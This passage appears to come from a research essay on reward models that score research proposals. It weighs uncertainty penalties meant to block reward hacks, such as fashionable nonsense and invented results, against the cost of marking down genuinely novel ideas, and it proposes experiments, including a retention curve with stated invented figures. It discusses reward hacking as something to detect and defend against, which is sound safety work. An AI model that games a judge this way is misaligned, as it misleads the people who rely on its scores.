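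Each idea would appear once as a conventional abstract and once in an odd form, such as an unusual layout or vocabulary from another discipline. Scientists would check that both versions express the same idea. The researchers would then add 100 known reward hacks written as conventional abstracts, including fashionable nonsense and invented results, and match the texts for length. For every text, they would record ensemble disagreement, embedding distance and a caution predictor's error.

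The table shows how to read each detector's results. The first three columns give uncertainty relative to a familiar idea written in ordinary prose.

| Novel idea, ordinary prose | Familiar idea, odd prose | Hack, ordinary prose | Effect of penalizing uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Higher | Blocks hacks at little cost to originality |
| Higher | Higher | Higher | Blocks hacks and new ideas |
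| Higher | Same | Same | Blocks new ideas and misses hacks |
| Same | Higher | Same | Penalizes unusual writing and misses hacks |

With 100 ideas in each group, the experiment would probably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations in uncertainty. A useful summary would be the probability that a randomly chosen hack has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen novel idea of good quality. A value near 1 would mean that the detector mainly finds errors, and a value near 0.5 would mean that it can't distinguish the two. Below 0.5, a penalty on uncertainty would lower the scores of good new ideas more than those of hacks. Results might well differ between detectors.

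This part of the experiment relies on scientists' opinions about which novel ideas are good. Researchers could instead use historical papers whose outcomes are known. For example, they could train an ensemble of judges only on papers published through 2016, then have it score the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. They would repeat the test with other important departures from earlier work, using other cutoff dates.

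The underlying language models would also have to predate the papers, or they would already have learned which ones succeeded. That probably means pretraining new models on old text. This is feasible at a scale of 3 billion parameters, since Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained 15 models of up to that size. Tong and colleagues' judge, also 3 billion parameters, reached 72.8% at predicting citations, although it started from a modern language model.

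Along with famous successes, the researchers would have to include equally unusual papers from the same years that led nowhere, chosen without regard to their scores. If the judges were uncertain about the transformer paper, they might have been just as uncertain about hundreds of these failures. The researchers should also record the average estimate separately from the uncertainty, since a low estimate can get a breakthrough rejected even without a penalty for uncertainty.

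## How much should an unfamiliar idea be marked down?

Even a penalty that responded only to real uncertainty would lower the scores of new ideas, and part of that reduction would be correct, because a high score means less when the judge is unreliable. Suppose a reward model gives an unfamiliar proposal 2 points, and proposals like it turn out to be worth 0.4 points on average. A discount of 1.6 points is then accurate. Only the part of a discount beyond the accurate amount makes the laboratory too conservative.

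### Why the best-looking idea disappoints

The case for a large discount starts from an effect that Smith and Winkler (2006) named in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The option with the highest estimate is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate probably contains a positive error. If three options are all worth zero and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 options it averages about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post about the paper. With 1,000 ideas from a generator, it would be about 3.2.

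The effect is weaker when the options differ in true value, because the best option is then chosen more often for its true value. Smith and Winkler (2007) report in a correction to their paper that the effect weakens more slowly than they first calculated. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the corrected expected disappointment is 0.54, up from the original 0.22, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

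Their remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a distribution that describes how valuable such options usually are. Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and a score $s$ is the true value plus independent noise with variance $v$. The best estimate of the true value is then

$$\hat\mu = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + v}\,(s - m).$$

With a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and a score of 2, the corrected estimate is $2/1.25 = 1.6$ if the noise variance is 0.25, and $2/5 = 0.4$ if the noise variance is 4.

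When all the scores are equally noisy, this correction shrinks them by the same factor, so the same idea still ranks first. It changes the choice when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a generator writes 500 familiar ideas and 500 unfamiliar ones, with the same prior for both kinds. The familiar ideas are scored with a noise variance of 0.25 and the unfamiliar ones with a noise variance of 4. The top familiar score will be about 3.4 and the top unfamiliar score about 6.8. After correction, the familiar idea is worth about 2.7 and the unfamiliar one about 1.4. A laboratory that trusted the raw scores would nearly always choose an unfamiliar idea and get about half the value it would get by using the corrected scores.

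A strong enough variance penalty also favors the familiar idea here, but it can push an above-average score below the prior mean. With $\lambda = 1$, the idea with a score of 2 and a noise variance of 4 ends up at −2, although the prior mean is 0. The Bayesian correction pulls an estimate toward the prior mean and never past it, because noise makes a score less informative without making the idea itself worse. The two methods also move scores below the prior mean in opposite directions. With the same noise, the correction raises a score of −2 to −0.4, while the penalty lowers it to −6.

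At $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty lowers the idea with a score of 2 to 0, below its accurate value of 0.4. That idea then ranks below a dull familiar one with a score of 0.2 and a noise variance of 0.25, which is lowered to 0.075, even though the familiar idea is worth only 0.16. The same coefficient lowers the unfamiliar idea that scored 6.8 only to 4.8, which is far too little. Any coefficient below about 0.9 would leave that idea ahead of the best familiar one. A fixed penalty can therefore be too large for moderately promising new ideas and too small for the extreme scores that heavy selection produces.

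The size of the markdown depends on the prior, and a commenter on the forum post objects that the right prior isn't obvious. If unfamiliar ideas have a mean value of −1, the noisy score of 2 implies a value of −0.4. If they have a mean of 0 but a variance of 4, the same score implies a value of 1.0. A laboratory can estimate the mean and variance only from how earlier unfamiliar ideas turned out.

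### Attractive ideas that lost their lead

Two linked studies followed research ideas from proposal to result. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 49 researchers contributed ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Then 79 reviewers scored these and ideas from a language model without knowing the source of each, and rated the model's ideas significantly more novel.

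For the follow-up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. People wrote 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, generated the other 24. Each researcher received a random idea within a preferred topic, could change experimental details but not the method, and wrote a short paper. 58 reviewers wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers. The table gives average scores out of 10.

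| Criterion | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four criteria, and the model's ideas lost their lead. They ended up below the human ideas on each criterion, but with only 43 projects, those final differences could be due to chance.

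The optimizer's curse doesn't fully explain this drop, because the executors did not choose ideas by their scores, and unbiased errors would have left the group's average unchanged. The first reviewers evidently overrated the model's ideas as a group. Si and colleagues found that these reviewers often assumed a proposed method would work. The later reviewers saw the results and noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Six of the model's ideas originally included human evaluations, which the executors replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. Excluding those six did not change the conclusion.

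The first scores were also poor predictors of the later ones. The correlation between the overall scores before and after was −0.09 for the model's ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. In the worked example, a noise variance of 4 corresponds to a correlation of 0.45 between score and true value, so these scores may have needed an even larger correction. But with 24 ideas, the uncertainty around −0.09 runs from about −0.48 to 0.32, and noise in the later reviews also weakens the correlation.

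These results justify discounting a proposal's initial appeal. They are weaker evidence for discounting unfamiliarity, because they compare ideas by source and don't establish that the most unusual ideas lost the most points. The model's ideas lost 1.35 points more than the human ones on the overall score, so a laboratory choosing between the two sources could subtract that amount from the scores of the model's ideas.

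A judge can also prefer a version of an idea that nobody has tried. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) reports a blind study of 26 pairs, each made up of an idea that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite of it. A judge who read only the final text rated the rewrite higher in 10 pairs, and giving the judge a retrieval tool did not prevent this. The result shows how easily text can sway a judge, but it doesn't prove that the judge was wrong, because some of those rewrites might have worked better.

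### What happened to novel papers

Novelty looks better when judged by citations. Wang, Veugelers and Paula Stephan examined 661,643 research articles from 2001 and followed their citations for 15 years. They counted an article as novel if its reference list paired journals that no earlier article had cited together, and they gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. About 89% of articles had no new pair. The top 1% of each field by novelty are "highly novel", and the other articles with a new pair are "moderately novel". The table compares both groups with articles that had no new pair, adjusting for field, number of references and authorship.

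| Outcome | Moderately novel | Highly novel |
|---|---|---|
| Average citations | 3% higher | 16% higher |
| Dispersion of citations | No clear difference | 18% higher |
| Odds of reaching the top 1% | 13% higher | 57% higher |
| Odds of the lowest 10% over the middle 80% | 5% lower | 15% higher |
| Years before a clear advantage in reaching the top 1% | 9 | 4 |

Highly novel articles were thus more likely both to fail and to become very influential. A 57% increase in the odds would raise a 1% chance of a major success only to about 1.6%. Moderately novel articles were slightly less likely to fail than ordinary ones, so the extra risk of failure came only with the most unusual combinations.

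How much to discount an unfamiliar idea depends on when the laboratory measures success. With citation windows shorter than three years, highly novel articles were less likely than ordinary ones to be in the top 1% by citations, so a reward model trained on early citations would be right to mark them down if early citations were the goal. Over 15 years, the same articles would deserve a small premium. They also had 95% higher odds of being among the most cited in other fields. In their own field they had no clear advantage, and for the first seven years they were at a disadvantage. Specialists' early opinions would therefore be a poor basis for the prior.

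The main weakness of this evidence for setting a discount is that it covers only published work. If scientists abandon most of their unusual projects before writing a paper, the average unfamiliar proposal could be much worse than the average novel article. The main measure also counted a new pairing only if a later article reused it within three years, which could exclude some failures. Wang and Veugelers found similar results without this condition, however. An idea generator can also produce nonsense that no scientist would have submitted.

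### Judging projects by the average or by the best

A higher chance of both failure and success can be good or bad, depending on how the laboratory counts results. Suppose familiar projects have an average value of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and unfamiliar ones an average of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the laboratory carries out $n$ independent projects and builds on the best, its expected result is

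$$\mu + \sigma\, m_n,$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Projects carried out | $m_n$ | Best familiar project | Best unfamiliar project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.28 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.77 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.25 | 4.26 |

A laboratory that cares about the average result of its projects should choose familiar ones however many it runs, but if it cares about the best result, it should prefer unfamiliar ones as soon as it can run two.

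For three projects, $m_n$ is 0.85, the same number as the expected disappointment in Smith and Winkler's example. There, the spread was in the errors of the estimates, so the advantage of the highest one vanished when the true value came out. Here the spread is in the results themselves, and the laboratory keeps it. Pessimism is therefore a reasonable response to noisy scores, but a penalty that also charges for spread in true values removes the projects that a laboratory in search of an exceptional result should want. (Testing before committing exploits the same kind of spread.)

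The benefit shrinks if the projects tend to fail together. If their results have a pairwise correlation of $\rho$, the expected value of the best one falls to $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\,m_n$. With a correlation of 0.8, the best of ten unfamiliar projects has an expected value of only 1.53, less than the 1.77 from ten independent familiar ones. An idea generator that keeps proposing variations on one strange assumption would give a laboratory correlated projects like these.

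The argument also assumes that a failed project wastes only the money spent on it. That is roughly true of a paper that nobody cites, but not of a medical trial that injures patients. Suppose each unfamiliar project in the table also carries a 1% chance of an accident that does 50 points of harm. The expected harm from ten projects is then 5 points, more than the 2.81 that the best of them is worth. With 100 projects, the expected harm is 50 and the best result is only 4.26. Each further project adds the same expected harm but improves the best result by less than the one before. When accidents can do this much harm, a laboratory can't accept many failures for the sake of a rare success, so a heavy discount is easier to justify.

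### When caution wins on fixed data

Suppose a laboratory must choose one direction from existing records, with no further experiments. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compare optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules for this problem. For each option $i$, with $n_i$ records and an average result of $\hat\mu_i$, the rules calculate

$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

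and choose the option with the highest total. A positive $\alpha$ makes the rule optimistic, zero makes it neutral, and a negative $\alpha$ makes it pessimistic. If one direction has 100 records that average 0.6 and another has four that average 0.8, the two tie at $\alpha = -0.5$. Below that value the rule chooses the familiar direction, and above it the unfamiliar one.

The rules are nearly equivalent in the worst case. Xiao and colleagues prove that for every $\alpha$ in a certain range around zero, the worst-case loss is within a logarithmic factor of the best that any rule can achieve. Rashidinejad and colleagues' argument for pessimism is consistent with this because they measured performance by how well the records cover the best option. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of records for each option and consider every possible set of true values, including those where the best option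 has hardly any records.

The rules differ greatly in particular cases. Suppose some directions are good and others are bad. If the records cover only good directions, the pessimistic rule chooses one of them, while the optimistic rule can choose an untested bad one. If the records cover all the bad directions and none of the good ones, the pessimistic rule stays with a bad direction, while the optimistic rule finds a good one. The neutral rule has a strong guarantee only when the records cover some good direction and everything worse than it, and then the other two rules also do well.

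Pessimism wins more often as the number of options grows. Suppose $m$ of $k$ options, chosen at random, have unlimited records and the others have one each. The probability that the pessimistic rule has a better guarantee than the optimistic one is at least

$$1 - \frac{m!\,(k-m)!}{k!}.$$

This figure is 50% when one of two options is well recorded, but 99.6% when five of ten are. In simulations of such problems, the share where pessimism did best also approached 100% as the number of options grew.

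The assumption that options with records are chosen at random is doubtful for research. If scientists have mostly studied the promising directions, the case for pessimism is stronger than the formula suggests. But if a field has spent decades on directions that have stopped producing much, its records may cover almost exactly the worst remaining options, which is the rare case where optimism does better. The comparison also scores a single choice by its expected value, so it doesn't count the benefit of pursuing several directions at once.

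Xiao and colleagues prove that any rule that does well on one problem does far worse than some alternative on another. They still justify pessimism by a different standard, which allows larger losses when the value of the best option is hard to estimate even for someone who knows which option it is. Like the guarantee of Jin and colleagues, this standard is lenient about missing a breakthrough when the records contain no evidence of it.

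### Measuring the excess

If a defense subtracts $\lambda u$ from an idea's score, where $u$ is its measure of the noise variance $v$, the excess discount is

$$\lambda u - \frac{v}{\tau^2 + v}\,(s - m).$$

The first row of the table uses the noisy example from above, with $\lambda = 0.5$. Each of the other rows changes one number.

| Case | Penalty | Accurate discount | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
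| Score 2, noise variance 4, prior mean 0, prior variance 1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Defense measures a noise variance of 8 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| True values vary more (prior variance 4) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unfamiliar ideas are worse on average (prior mean −1) | 2.0 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| Score is 6.8 | 2.0 | 5.4 | −3.4 |

The excess penalty is largest when the defense counts odd wording or an unusual layout as uncertainty, and it is also large in fields where unfamiliar ideas differ widely in value. It is small, or even negative (meaning the penalty is too weak), when most unfamiliar ideas are nonsense or when the laboratory keeps only the highest-scoring of a great many proposals. There are no reliable estimates of these quantities for research proposals, so a laboratory would do better to measure the penalty's effect directly.

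It could do this with a retention curve. Researchers would carry out a large sample of unfamiliar proposals, chosen without regard to their scores, and record which succeeded. They would mix these with familiar proposals and known reward hacks, then apply the defense at several strengths, each time admitting the same number of top-scoring proposals. The curve would plot the share of successful unfamiliar proposals retained against the number of hacks admitted. The results might look like these invented ones.

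| $\lambda$ | Successful unfamiliar ideas retained (of 50) | Hacks admitted (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 27 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 12 |
| 1 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |

Twenty successes are missing even at $\lambda = 0$ because the reward model underestimates them. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 loses six more successes and blocks 68 hacks. Raising it further to 2 loses another 21 successes and blocks only three more hacks, presumably because the judges agree about the hacks that remain. If gaining a success matters five times as much as blocking a hack, 0.5 is the best setting in the table, but at ten times as much, 0.25 is better.

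Researchers should repeat the count with each success weighted by its value, because one exceptional idea may matter more than the other 49. They should also judge success over as long a period as they can. With a three-year citation window, some of the best unfamiliar ideas would count as failures, and a harsh penalty would look nearly harmless.

At the success rate and cost per trial assumed earlier for small language models, finding 50 successes would take about 2,500 trials and $1.6 million. Each retained share would still have a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, though comparisons between penalty strengths would be more precise because they use the same ideas. Using published papers would be cheaper, but they leave out projects that failed before publication, and current judges may remember how the ideas in famous papers turned out.

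A retention curve also describes selection from a fixed set of proposals. During training, a penalty changes which proposals the policy writes, and the count misses any idea that would have succeeded but was never written. To include that loss, a laboratory would have to train a separate policy at each penalty strength and carry out a sample of each one's proposals.
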